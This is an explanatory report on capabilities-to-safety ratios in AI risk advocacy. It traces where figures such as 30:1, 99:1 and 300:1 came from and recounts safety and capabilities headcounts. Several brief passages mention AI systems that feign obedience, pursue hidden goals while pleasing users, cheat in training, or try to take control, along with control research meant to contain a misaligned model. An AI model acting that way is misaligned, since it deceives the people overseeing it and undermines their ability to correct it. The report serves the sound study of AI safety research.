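# Capabilities-to-Safety Ratios in AI Risk Advocacy: Where the Figures Came From and What They Show

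## What do these ratios compare?

A capabilities-to-safety ratio compares the resources that go into making artificial intelligence more powerful with those that go into keeping it from causing harm. People who warn about AI risk quote such ratios to argue that safety gets too few resources. The stated figures range from 30:1 to 10,000:1, always with capabilities first.

Three of the best-known claims date from 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that spring, spoke at the Collision technology conference in Toronto of "99 very smart people trying to make AI better" and one trying to work out how to stop it from taking over, as Boran reported in *Godfather of AI*. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner put the ratio at about 300:1, comparing some 100,000 machine-learning researchers with 300 who worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue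 the goals people intend. In October, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked major tech companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use, a demand referred to here as the one-third call, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*.

Hinton's line is a figure of speech about clever people, and he did not say whether he meant one company or the whole world. Aschenbrenner gave a rough estimate of a worldwide workforce. The one-third call is a request about money, so counting researchers could not prove it true or false. Safety also means something different in each.

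### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Examples include training a larger model and finding a way to train the same model for half the money. Safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, similarly describes capability research as training stronger models and testing better methods, and safety research as making those models less likely to do harm.

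In the narrow sense, safety research aims only to prevent loss of control, where an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can stop it. In the broad sense, it also covers robustness (behaving predictably in new situations), bias and misuse. Hinton's lone researcher works on safety in the narrow sense. The research agenda that Bengio and colleagues present alongside the one-third call is broad, and includes both methods for reducing bias and work on systems that might feign obedience. Alignment research is only part of safety research, so a count of alignment researchers leaves out, for example, people who work to prevent criminal use of models. A narrower count gives a more lopsided ratio for the same workforce.

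No authority decides which research counts as AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University tracks AI research by topic. Its *How we define AI safety* says the field has no journal of record and no single category in the leading research repositories, so ETO had to write its own definition before it could count anything.

### Work that fits both definitions

Training a chatbot on human feedback shows why it is hard to sort work into capabilities and safety. A language model first learns to predict the next word of web text, which is a different task from following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's Alignment team trained the company's GPT-3 model to do the second task. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3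 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they trained the language model by trial and error to give answers that score well with the reward model. They named the result InstructGPT, and OpenAI later used the same method for ChatGPT.

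This is alignment research by purpose, and some of the results are what a safety researcher would hope for. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It gave about a quarter fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked for respect, though it did no better on bias. But the contractors also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Getting preferred answers from a model less than a hundredth the size fits any reading of "better or more cheaply". For that reason, a researcher commenting on the release in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommended the work to "even purely capabilities focused folks". However, scores fell on several standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call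 an "alignment tax". They recovered much of it by mixing some of the original training into the last step.

How researchers are classified can change a ratio substantially. In a hypothetical lab of 100 researchers, 5 work on safety by anyone's definition and 20 train models on human feedback. Counting those 20 as capabilities researchers gives a ratio of 95 to 5, or 19:1, while counting them as safety researchers gives 75 to 25, or 3:1.

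The overlap also appears in other work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models score higher on safety tests just because they are more capable. They combined a dozen capability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on that score. The correlations were 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, two tests of how much people like a model's answers. Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two "alignment" tests behave much like capability tests.

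Ren and colleagues would therefore count work as safety research only if progress on its goals can be measured separately from general gains in capability. Much work on human preferences would then no longer count. Their evidence does not fully support excluding it, because both tests measure whether people like an answer. Neither would detect a model that pleases its users while pursuing some other goal, which is the failure that worries many alignment researchers most.

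### People, money, computing power and publications

Even with the definitions fixed, there are four different things to count.

A headcount ratio compares the number of people working on capabilities with the number working on safety. Careful counters convert part-time workers into full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two researchers who each spend half their week on safety count as one. They still have to decide whether an engineer who keeps the data center running works on capabilities, and whether a lawyer drafting AI policy works on safety.

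A spending ratio depends on whether the money counted is salaries and grants, a whole R&D budget, or capital expenditure, meaning spending on lasting assets such as data centers and chips. Writers easily switch from counting people to counting money. For example, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, began with safety staff who "might fit on a single transatlantic flight" and a few lines later compared investment in safety roles, which looked "like a rounding error", with the money going into more powerful systems.

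Computing power, or compute, matters because experiments on large models need many chips, and a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) never has enough for everyone who wants them. Gan models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers. The starting split of 50, 5 and 45 percent is an assumption and does not describe any real company.

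Publications are the easiest for outsiders to check. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, from April 2024, reported ETO's finding that safety made up 2% of AI research. A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to sort 55,794 papers accepted at three big machine-learning conferences by title and abstract. It put the safety share at 0.3% for 2019 and 8.3% for 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. Both figures come from the same method, so the increase shows real growth. The gap between 2% and 8.3% is harder to interpret because ETO looked at a much wider pool of papers, in earlier years, with a different definition of safety. The conference count's definition falls between broad and narrow, since it includes adversarial robustness but puts fairness and truthfulness in separate classes.

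Publications are a poor guide to how a company divides its effort between safety and capabilities. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, the reverse of what their reputations would suggest. Commenters questioned the results, noting that Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched, and that DeepMind publishes a good deal of natural science. A more serious problem is that the leading companies publish safety work more freely than the research that makes their best models more capable, which they rarely publish. A company could therefore put nearly all of its effort into capabilities and still publish mostly safety research.

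The four counts can give very different ratios for the same company. In an invented example, a company employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, and 40 of them work on safety. It spends another $4 billion a year on chips for research, and the safety researchers get 2 percent of those chips. Because it keeps its training methods secret, 30 of the 50 papers it publishes are on safety.

| Unit | Capabilities | Safety | Ratio |
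|---|---|---|---|
| People | 960 | 40 | 24:1 |
| Computing power for research | 98% | 2% | 49:1 |
| Money (salaries and chips) | $4.88 billion | $0.12 billion | about 41:1 |
| Publications | 20 | 30 | about 0.7:1 |

A critic could quote a ratio of 49:1 for a company while its press office announced that most of its papers concern safety, and both would be telling the truth. Ratios for a whole field can differ just as much depending on whether they count researchers or chips, because universities have many researchers and few chips.

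### Turning a ratio into a share

Advocates state some of these figures as ratios and others as a safety share, which is safety as a percentage of a total. A ratio of *r*:1 means that one unit in every *r* + 1 goes to safety, so the share is 1 ÷ (*r* + 1). Conversely, a share *s*, written as a fraction, gives *r* = (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*.

| Ratio | Safety share |
|---|---|
| 10,000:1 | 0.01% |
| 300:1 | 0.33% |
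| 99:1 | 1% |
| 30:1 | 3.2% |
| 3:1 | 25% |
| 2:1 | 33.3% |
| 1:1 | 50% |

The usual mistake in converting an N:1 capabilities-to-safety ratio to safety's share of the total is to divide 1 by N instead of N + 1. This makes almost no difference at 300:1, but at 2:1 it gives a half instead of a third.

The formula works only when capabilities and safety together make up the whole total. In Gan's starting split, safety gets 5 percent of all compute, so the formula would give 19:1. The actual ratio is 10:1, because capabilities gets 50 percent and the other 45 percent goes to customers. The conference share of 8.3 percent would mean about 11:1 if every other paper were capabilities research, but some are about fairness or truthfulness, so the true ratio is lower. A one-third share means 2:1 only if the other two thirds all go to capabilities.

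Two companies can devote the same share of compute to safety and have different ratios. Suppose a developer with Gan's starting split raises safety from 5 to 15 percent of its compute. If the ten points come from compute used to serve customers, capability research keeps its 50 percent and the ratio is 3.3:1. If they come from capability research, its share falls to 40 percent and the ratio is 2.7:1. The ratio also doesn't measure the amount of compute safety receives. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so a safety team with a constant 5 percent has twice as much after half a year, though the ratio is unchanged.

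### What the split is and what it should be

Hinton's 99:1 and Aschenbrenner's 300:1 are claims about what the split is, while the one-third call is about what it should be. A better count could prove either ratio wrong, but arguing for or against the one-third call requires other kinds of reasons, such as how much good further safety work would do and what society would give up to fund it.

Speakers often describe the current ratio and recommend a different one without separating the two claims. Right after comparing 99 people to one, Hinton added "maybe you want it more balanced", and he also suggested that governments encourage the big companies to put "comparable resources" into understanding how AI might go wrong. Taken literally, "comparable resources" would mean a ratio near 1:1. A listener could accept 99:1 as a fair description and still want a good argument before agreeing that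 the ratio should be near 1:1.

Prescriptive claims also use different units. In a November 2026 forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) asked AI companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach a set score on an index of AI capabilities. A quarter of compute is not necessarily a smaller commitment than a third of R&D budgets, since a company might meet either target without meeting the other.

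Famous scientists, young researchers, newspaper columnists and anonymous forum users have all made these claims, and they tend to count whatever suits their audience. Aschenbrenner wanted good machine-learning researchers to move into alignment, so he counted researchers. Bengio and colleagues were writing to companies and public funders, who control budgets, so they counted budgets. Hinton was speaking to a hall of technology people and Olson was writing for Bloomberg readers, and both chose a comparison that anyone could picture.

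## Where did the headcount ratios come from?

People worried about AI risk had put much more work into estimating the number of safety researchers than the number of capabilities researchers. By 2022, several had estimated the size of the safety field, usually by going through its organizations one at a time, but they had only round numbers for capabilities. Benjamin Todd and Leopold Aschenbrenner each compared a round number for capabilities researchers with an estimate of the safety field. Tristan Harris quoted a ratio without giving either number, and Geoffrey Hinton's comparison probably wasn't based on a count.

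### Estimates of the safety field

The oldest figures cover only safety researchers. Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, put their number at about 30 in 2017. Vox reported about 50 people in full-time technical safety work in 2020. In 2021 the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, who compile a yearly survey of the AI industry, found fewer than 100.

Three estimates for 2022 put the headcount at about 300. The one from 80,000 Hours covered people working on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It drew on AI Watch, a database of people and organizations in the field, and had a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. Stephen McAleese, who later updated his work in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), counted full-time equivalents in technical research. His estimates for about twenty groups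 added up to 277, with a range from 99 to 558. In October, *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) gave its estimate for safety researchers at large AI labs.

These estimates support one another less than they seem to. 80,000 Hours counted everyone who worked on existential risk from AI, while McAleese's 300 left out about 100 people in non-technical work such as policy. He also knew the 80,000 Hours figure and compared his own with it. Benaich and Hogarth's launch announcement placed their 300 at large labs, but their slide in State of AI (2022) described 300 people working full-time on AI safety, without saying where. The slide is more believable, because McAleese estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 55 technical safety researchers between them, and that most of the rest worked at universities or nonprofits, or on their own.

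None of these estimates is a ratio. Searches found no headcount ratio before 2022 from two likely sources: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 that later turned to AI risk, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. The earliest ratio they found is Todd's.

### Todd's thousand to one

Todd posted his figures in a Twitter thread in 2022. He was responding to the idea that AI safety had become saturated, so that another person joining the field would add little. He replied that only about ten groups worked on it, with about ten researchers each, or about 100 people worldwide. He put the number of researchers working on AI capabilities at 100,000 or more, which gives a ratio of at least 1,000:1.

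The 100 is a rough count, and anyone who knew the field could have checked it by naming the ten groups. The 100,000 is harder to assess because no source for it could be found. McAleese, who cited the thread the same year, thought 100,000 was much too high. He would count someone as a capabilities researcher only if their work advanced the state of the art. That excludes, for example, a hospital team that trains a standard image model to read X-rays, even though its members work in machine learning. He still thought it almost certain that capabilities researchers outnumbered safety researchers.

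Todd didn't need the larger number to be accurate. If only 100 people in the world work on AI safety, it is hard to call the field full, whether 10,000 or 100,000 people work on capabilities. The number's accuracy mattered more once other people began to quote the ratio by itself as a measure of how unbalanced AI research had become.

### The missing source for 30:1

Harris and Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. On 9 March 2023 they gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" to a private gathering of technologists in San Francisco, where Steve Wozniak of Apple introduced them. They also gave versions of it in New York and Washington. The Center released the talk as a podcast on 24 March and put the San Francisco video on YouTube on 5 April. The video has had 3.6 million views, according to *The AI Dilemma*, the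 Center's page about the talk and its influence. The talk's headcount ratio probably reached more people outside the field directly than any other from that year.

In the transcript of Harris and Raskin's talk, the speakers raise and reject a series of reassuring ideas: that companies would at least release the technology slowly, that they would at least keep it away from children, and that there must be plenty of safety researchers. Harris answers the last idea in one sentence, saying that the field has "a 30 to one gap" between people "building and doing gain of function research on AIs" and people who work on safety. He gives no source and goes straight on to the decline of academic research compared with work at the big AI companies.

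In biology, gain-of-function research means giving an organism, often a virus, abilities it did not have, such as spreading more easily. In 2023 many listeners knew the phrase from the argument over whether Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory. Harris used it as a much more alarming name for something close to capabilities research. Taken literally, his comparison group is narrower than Todd's because it leaves out the many researchers who study existing methods or apply them to other sciences. But it might include people Todd left out, since "building" an AI system takes engineers who would not call themselves researchers.

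The speakers also did not make clear whether "safety" meant work on AI harms in general or only on the risk of human extinction. Most of the talk was about harms such as scams, fake voices and a chatbot giving bad advice to a child, and the speakers said they had not come to discuss an "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI system smarter than people destroys them. That suggests the broader meaning. But the talk opened with a survey about human extinction, and Harris returned to it immediately after the passage on safety researchers.

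The Center for Humane Technology's own notes on the talk give no source for the 30:1 ratio. The Center published a fairly thorough list of citations with the video, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), in the order of the talk. The list has a reference for the Snapchat chatbot, which the speakers discussed just before the ratio, followed directly by one for the share of large-scale AI results that come from academia, which Harris raised just after it. The notes for the podcast version, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), describe safety researchers as "in short supply" but give no number. The Center's later page about the talk doesn't name a source either.

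The best candidate elsewhere is the State of AI slide by Benaich and Hogarth, published five months before the talk. Its heading describes AI safety as "extremely neglected", and beside the estimate of 300 safety researchers is a chart titled "Researchers by venue/field", with the label "30x". The number and the subject both match the talk. A presentation on AI risk in early 2023 could easily have drawn on the slide, since Benaich and Hogarth's widely read survey had just given safety its own section for the first time. No document links the slide to the talk, though, so this remains an inference.

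If Harris took the figure from the slide, he changed what it compared. In machine learning, a venue is usually a conference or journal where researchers publish. Thirty times 300 is 9,000, which fits a single large conference much better than all of AI research. The slide also calls safety researchers "orders of magnitude fewer" than those in the broader field, and two orders of magnitude is a hundredfold difference. So Benaich and Hogarth probably did not mean 30x as the gap between safety and all of AI. Nothing on the slide concerns gain-of-function research.

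Harris may also have heard the number from someone. In an April 2026 podcast interview (transcript published by The Singju Post), he recalled that he and Raskin had interviewed "the top 100 people in AI" in January 2023 and turned the results into the talk. In the talk itself, he mentioned dozens of phone calls with people in AI safety. An insider could have given him a ratio for one company or a personal impression of the field. That would explain why the citation list includes no source for the number, though an oversight would explain it too.

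### How Aschenbrenner reached 300:1

Aschenbrenner explained how he reached his figures more fully than any of the other speakers. He published *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* on his own website on 29 March 2023, twenty days after Harris and Raskin's San Francisco talk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He wrote the piece for readers who followed the debate from a distance and had the impression that many clever, well-funded people were already working on alignment.

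He reached the ratio in four steps:

1. A "recent post" had estimated 300 full-time technical safety researchers, a number he found plausible "if we're counting generously".
2. One large conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), had 30,000 attendees in 2021.
3. It therefore seemed plausible to him that at least 100,000 people did machine-learning or AI research in total.
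4. Dividing 100,000 by 300 gives 333, which he rounded to about 300:1.

The first step uses someone else's count, and the second uses an attendance figure for a single event. The third is a guess, in which Aschenbrenner multiplied the attendance by a little more than three without giving a reason for that factor. He was open about the uncertainty, writing "plausibly" and "seems plausible", but other people tend to leave those words out when they repeat a ratio.

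His labels also change. Near the top of the post, the 100,000 are "ML capabilities researchers", but further down they are everyone researching machine learning and AI. That is a larger group, because it includes safety researchers and everyone who uses the technology for something else, like the hospital team. He also changes "technical AI safety researchers" to "alignment researchers", which matters less because McAleese had defined AI safety narrowly, as work to reduce existential risk, and treated alignment as another name for it.

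Aschenbrenner also gave rough numbers for individual companies, and these are much less lopsided. He counted about 7 people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team out of some 400 staff, a ratio of about 56:1, or lower if only researchers count. (Scalable alignment means methods that would still work once people can no longer check what AI systems do.) He guessed that DeepMind had 10 to 20 such people among more than 1,000 staff, or at least 49:1. Anthropic had the lowest ratio, roughly 3:1 or 4:1, with 20 to 30 of its slightly more than 100 staff working on alignment and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He thought Google Brain had almost nobody doing this work.

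*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview from 2022, listed OpenAI with 100 capabilities researchers and 30 alignment researchers, or about 3:1. Much of the gap between this ratio and Aschenbrenner's 56:1 comes from who was counted. Aschenbrenner compared one team with the entire staff, including people who did no research. The overview compared alignment researchers with capabilities researchers, and its entry for OpenAI's alignment work included training on human feedback, the kind of work that produced InstructGPT. Aschenbrenner thought that method was useful for current models but unlikely to work on superhuman ones.

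He wrote that reading the research was what convinced him, so his case didn't rest on the ratio. He thought many alignment researchers were doing theory with little connection to real models, and most of the others were working on methods that would fail on smarter systems or were only loosely related to the problem. By that standard, even 300 was too high a count of alignment researchers. Readers who shared his view of the research would find the field small even at 30:1. Those who rejected it could accept his ratio and still think capable people were doing the important work.

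### Hinton's ninety-nine people

Hinton spoke at Collision in June 2023, on stage with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. The conference drew more than 30,000 startup founders, investors and technology workers, and, according to Arab News, most of them hoped to learn how to profit from AI.

The University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* gives the fullest account of the remark. Hinton was responding to the view that good AI would overcome the harm done by bad AI, and said he was not convinced. He wanted developers to study, while people were still smarter than an AI system, how it might try to take control. Immediately afterwards, he compared 99 people with one, beginning with "But right now", to show how far the companies were from doing this. He named no source for the comparison, and none of the reports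 of the event gives one.

Several things mark it as a figure of speech. The two numbers add up to 100, so he was saying "one in a hundred" more vividly. No survey counts "very smart people". In another interview, the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he made the same point without a number. He advised young researchers to look at how many people work on each side and then asked, "Where could you make the most impact?" According to the university's summary, he thought the imbalance was particularly strong at big technology companies, which is some reason to think he had companies like his former employer in mind at Collision too.

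As a worldwide headcount, 99:1 would fall between Harris's figure and Aschenbrenner's, with about 30,000 people working on capabilities for 300 safety researchers. Hinton never offered it as a worldwide headcount, and there is little point in correcting it to 80:1 or 250:1. A critic could reasonably object that safety's share was much larger than one in a hundred at some companies, most obviously Anthropic.

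### An unconfirmed figure from Suleyman

A similar ratio may appear in *The Coming Wave* (September 2023), by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and the writer Michael Bhaskar. The figures attributed to Suleyman are a few hundred safety researchers against 30,000 to 40,000 AI researchers. If "a few hundred" means 300, the ratio is between 100:1 and 133:1.

Searches found no quotation of the passage and no source for its numbers, so both the wording and the attribution remain unconfirmed. A review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology quotes Suleyman's call for "an Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety" and reports that the first of his ten proposals is to fund much more work on safety engineering. That aim would give him good reason to quote a headcount, but it does not show which one he used.

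If the figures are right, the larger one is important because a workforce of 30,000 to 40,000 is about a third of what Todd and Aschenbrenner assumed. This would suggest that Suleyman, who had helped to build one of the leading AI companies, either defined an AI researcher more strictly than they did or used a different estimate.

### Who borrowed from whom

| Speaker | Date | Ratio | Named source | Basis |
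|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | 2022 | at least 1,000:1 | None found for the 100,000 | Rough count of safety, unsourced round number for capabilities |
| Harris | 9 March 2023 | 30:1 | None | Unknown, possibly State of AI |
| Aschenbrenner | 29 March 2023 | about 300:1 | A "recent post" and ICML attendance | Estimate of safety from a list of groups, guess at capabilities |
| Hinton | June 2023 | 99:1 | None | Figure of speech |
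| Suleyman | September 2023 | 100:1 to 133:1 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The surest link is from McAleese to Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner said he took his figure of 300 from a recent post about full-time technical safety researchers, and a few months earlier McAleese had estimated that there were 300 such researchers.

Aschenbrenner probably came across Todd's thread the same way, because McAleese's review of earlier estimates, which contains the 300, also cites the thread and its figure of 100,000. If he took the 100,000 from there, his ratio is essentially Todd's with the estimate of the safety field updated from 100 to 300, which changes 1,000:1 to 333:1. But he might have chosen 100,000 independently, since people tend to pick round numbers like that when they have only a rough idea.

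There is no sign that Aschenbrenner used Harris's figure, though the podcast had come out five days before his post. Nothing connects Hinton's remark to the earlier ratios either. He could have heard any of them, since all were public by June, but he hardly needed a source to say "99 to one". Suleyman's book gives a similar ratio, but it came out after Hinton's remark, so it can't have been his source.

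Harris probably took his 30:1 ratio from Benaich and Hogarth's chart, though this is the least certain of the likely borrowings. It would also explain the most. If he did use their chart, and it compared the 300 safety researchers with a group thirty times larger, then he and Aschenbrenner both relied on an estimate of 300 people in safety. Harris's ratio would imply about 9,000 people on the other side, and Aschenbrenner's 100,000. The tenfold difference between the two most widely quoted estimates of spring 2023 would then come entirely from how many people were counted on the other side.

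## Do the headcount ratios survive a recount?

McAleese counted safety researchers in 2022 and again in 2025, but nobody seems to have made a similar count of capabilities researchers. Defensible estimates for 2022 differ by a factor of five for safety researchers and by a factor of more than sixty for the capabilities side. The ratio for that year therefore ranges from 1:1 to 333:1, depending on which estimates a speaker picks.

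### Counting safety researchers by organization

McAleese began his 2022 count with a list of organizations whose research aimed to reduce existential risk from AI. For each one he estimated the number of full-time researchers, gave low and high figures, and noted how confident he was. He trusted an organization's own staff page most, then answers from people who worked there, then the number of authors on its papers and posts, and LinkedIn least. The largest entry on the technical list, 80 of the 277 people, was for researchers outside the listed organizations. He compiled it by hand from people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and it included independent researchers, graduate students and participants in training programs.

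The estimate for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. McAleese first estimated that the center had 30. A reader who looked through the staff found perhaps six people doing recognizable alignment research. McAleese then rechecked the website, found 40 names, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns, and lowered his estimate to 25. His 2025 list gives the center 10.

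He got his range of 99 to 558 by separately adding up all the low figures and all the high ones. If his errors were independent, his figures would be too high for some organizations and too low for others, and the true total would almost certainly lie well inside that range. But a mistaken idea of who counts as a researcher would push all the figures in the same direction.

The non-technical total is less certain. It counts 86 people in policy, governance and similar work. McAleese's first version came to 93, and a reader argued for about 55, partly because some of the listed institutes had only a few people working on AI safety. McAleese thought the technical estimate was more accurate because technical research is easier to define. His rounded totals for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers.

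He repeated the count in September 2025. He used Google's Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organizations, then estimated their staff from their websites. This time the technical list came to 620 FTEs at active organizations and the non-technical list to 489, which he rounded to 600 and 500.

On these figures, technical safety research doubled in three years and non-technical work grew fivefold. Some of that growth comes from a more thorough search. The AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, with 15 people each on the 2025 list, were founded in 2017 and 2018 but are missing from the 2022 list. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 people, is another late addition. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, so its total may be slightly too high.

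### People the lists miss

Readers raised a bigger problem with the 2025 count. McAleese had estimated how many people work at AI safety organizations, but many people who do safety research work elsewhere. One academic said this was certainly true of technical safety research at universities. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who splits the week between ordinary benchmark tests and new alignment methods. His count leaves that person out. The count is also too high in places, because some of the listed organizations also do other work. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese had put at 25 FTEs, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

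Conference papers suggest that the omissions are larger. The count that used a language model to sort papers from three big machine-learning conferences also searched the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and found links to a known safety organization, training program or funder in only 150. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, but roughly five in six safety papers still came from people outside the network that McAleese's lists are designed to cover. Many of those people may have written one safety paper and then gone back to other work, so they would add fewer FTEs than their number suggests.

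80,000 Hours allowed for much more uncertainty, giving an interval of 100 to 1,500 people for 2022. That seems sensible because its source, AI Watch, lacked several well-known people and whole organizations such as the Alignment Research Center, according to one researcher. 80,000 Hours now thinks that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including staff at the big AI companies and universities, according to *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page on the field. That is several times McAleese's 1,100 for 2025, mostly because 80,000 Hours and McAleese count different groups of people.

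Searches found no 2026 edition of McAleese's count and no other count of the whole field for that year. The closest is Olson's column, which covered four AI companies and found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. That is 3.4%, or about 28 other employees for each safety employee. Around 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI, and two or three at xAI. McAleese had counted only 15 technical safety researchers and 10 governance staff at OpenAI the year before. OpenAI's safety staff cannot plausibly have grown eightfold in a few months, so Olson must have used a much broader definition.

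### Who goes to ICML?

On the capabilities side, the guess of 100,000 researchers in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* rests on ICML's 30,000 attendees.

That number is believable for 2021 but unusual. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025), which republishes figures from Stanford University's AI Index, shows a large spike in ICML attendance that year, probably because the conference took place online. The figures include online participants, and Our World in Data warns that virtual conferences draw bigger audiences and make attendance harder to measure. Someone who registers cheaply to watch two talks from home counts the same as someone who presents a paper in person.

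In-person conferences before the pandemic were much smaller. According to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*, six of the seven largest AI conferences had a total of 27,396 attendees in 2018, after growing by an average of 21% a year since 2011. At that rate, the total would have reached about 48,500 by 2021. This counts anyone who went to two conferences twice, but it leaves out the many researchers who go to none in a given year. Attendance therefore can't rule out a worldwide total of 100,000, but it gives little reason to choose that number over 50,000 or 200,000.

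It also isn't clear that most attendees are capabilities researchers. ICML and the two other leading machine-learning conferences accepted a total of 4,674 papers in 2021. If each paper had five authors and nobody wrote more than one, the three conferences would have had about 23,000 authors, fewer than the audience at ICML alone. So thousands of people at ICML had no paper there. They would have included students and engineers keeping up with the field, along with some safety researchers.

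Many authors do not work on capabilities either. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (the Almanac is its database of research trends) reports that roughly 10% of all English-language AI research is about AI for medicine. Such work, like the hospital team's X-ray reader, does little to make the leading models more powerful.

### One year, nine ratios

The table below divides the sizes of three groups by three estimates of the size of the safety field, all for 2022 or the following nine months. Both of McAleese's totals use a narrow definition of safety. Nobody published a headcount under a broad definition, so the table uses the top of the 80,000 Hours interval instead. Nobody published the number of research staff at frontier developers either, so the first row uses Aschenbrenner's March 2023 figures for all staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, about 1,500 people.

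| Comparison group | 300 technical safety researchers | 400, with non-technical work | 1,500, as a stand-in for a broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 staff at three frontier developers | 5:1 | about 4:1 | 1:1 |
| 30,000 to 40,000 AI researchers | 100:1 to 133:1 | 75:1 to 100:1 | 20:1 to 27:1 |
| 100,000 AI researchers | 333:1 | 250:1 | 67:1 |

The middle row uses the unconfirmed figure attributed to Suleyman. The top row is also rough, since leaving out managers, lawyers and other non-researchers would lower its ratios, and adding Google Brain or Meta would raise them.

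Harris's 30:1, Hinton's 99:1 and Aschenbrenner's 300:1 all fall within the table's range, so a recount doesn't refute them. But the range is wide enough to include almost any ratio a speaker might choose, so a recount doesn't confirm them either. Changing the comparison group has by far the larger effect, since moving down the first column multiplies the ratio by 67, while moving across any row divides it by five.

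The top row compares safety researchers worldwide with the staff of three companies, which makes safety look better staffed than it was. The bottom left cell makes it look worse staffed, because it compares people working on one specific danger with everyone in machine learning. Comparing people inside the same companies avoids both problems. If about 55 of the 1,500 staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were technical safety researchers, as McAleese estimated, about 1,445 did something else. That is a ratio of 26:1, and it would be lower if it left out people who do no research. Olson's 2026 figures give a similar ratio, 28:1, though the agreement may be luck, given how differently she and McAleese defined safety staff.

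The most solid result is that safety researchers were outnumbered. This held in every cell except the one that combines the highest estimate of the safety field's size with the smallest comparison group.

Combining counts from different years can make a growing imbalance look like a shrinking one. Dividing Aschenbrenner's 100,000 by McAleese's 600 for 2025 gives 167:1, half the original 333:1, but this ignores three years of growth in the capabilities field. One reader of the 2025 count pointed out that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size and that the number of machine-learning papers doubled about every two years, and estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year. At those rates, 100,000 people in 2022 would have become 220,000 to 274,000 by 2025, and the ratio would have risen to between 366:1 and 457:1. These ratios are no more reliable than the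 original because the starting figure is still a guess, but they show that the safety field can grow and still fall further behind.

### A narrower definition of safety

Even McAleese's technical total looks too high to someone who cares only about AI systems far more capable than people. In *PSA* (June 2026), Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett argued that almost nobody was working directly on how to align a superintelligent AI. They wrote the post after talking to someone who assumed that a large fraction of the safety community was.

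Nguyen and Barnett listed only a few exceptions: the Alignment Research Center, probably a new organization called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered people at universities or on their own. They wrote that most of the rest of the field did less direct work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, working on policy, and researching control, which means limiting the damage that a misaligned model could cause. They did not call this a mistake, and both work on AI safety problems other than alignment.

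They gave no headcount, but McAleese's 2025 list gives a sense of scale. It has four people at the Alignment Research Center and eight at three small groups that study the mathematics of goal-directed agents. If DeepMind, Sequent and the independents bring the total to 30, replacing 600 safety researchers with 30 multiplies any headcount ratio by 20. A ratio of 300:1 then becomes 6,000:1 solely because fewer people are counted as safety researchers.

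Commenters disputed which work Nguyen and Barnett had counted. One estimated that "a few hundred people" did direct alignment work, including research on how to supervise models whose output people cannot easily check, why models cheat in training, and the inner workings of models. That count would give a ratio close to McAleese's. Another commenter found it odd to include DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, but exclude other methods for current models, since debate, like those methods, will not keep working at every level of capability.

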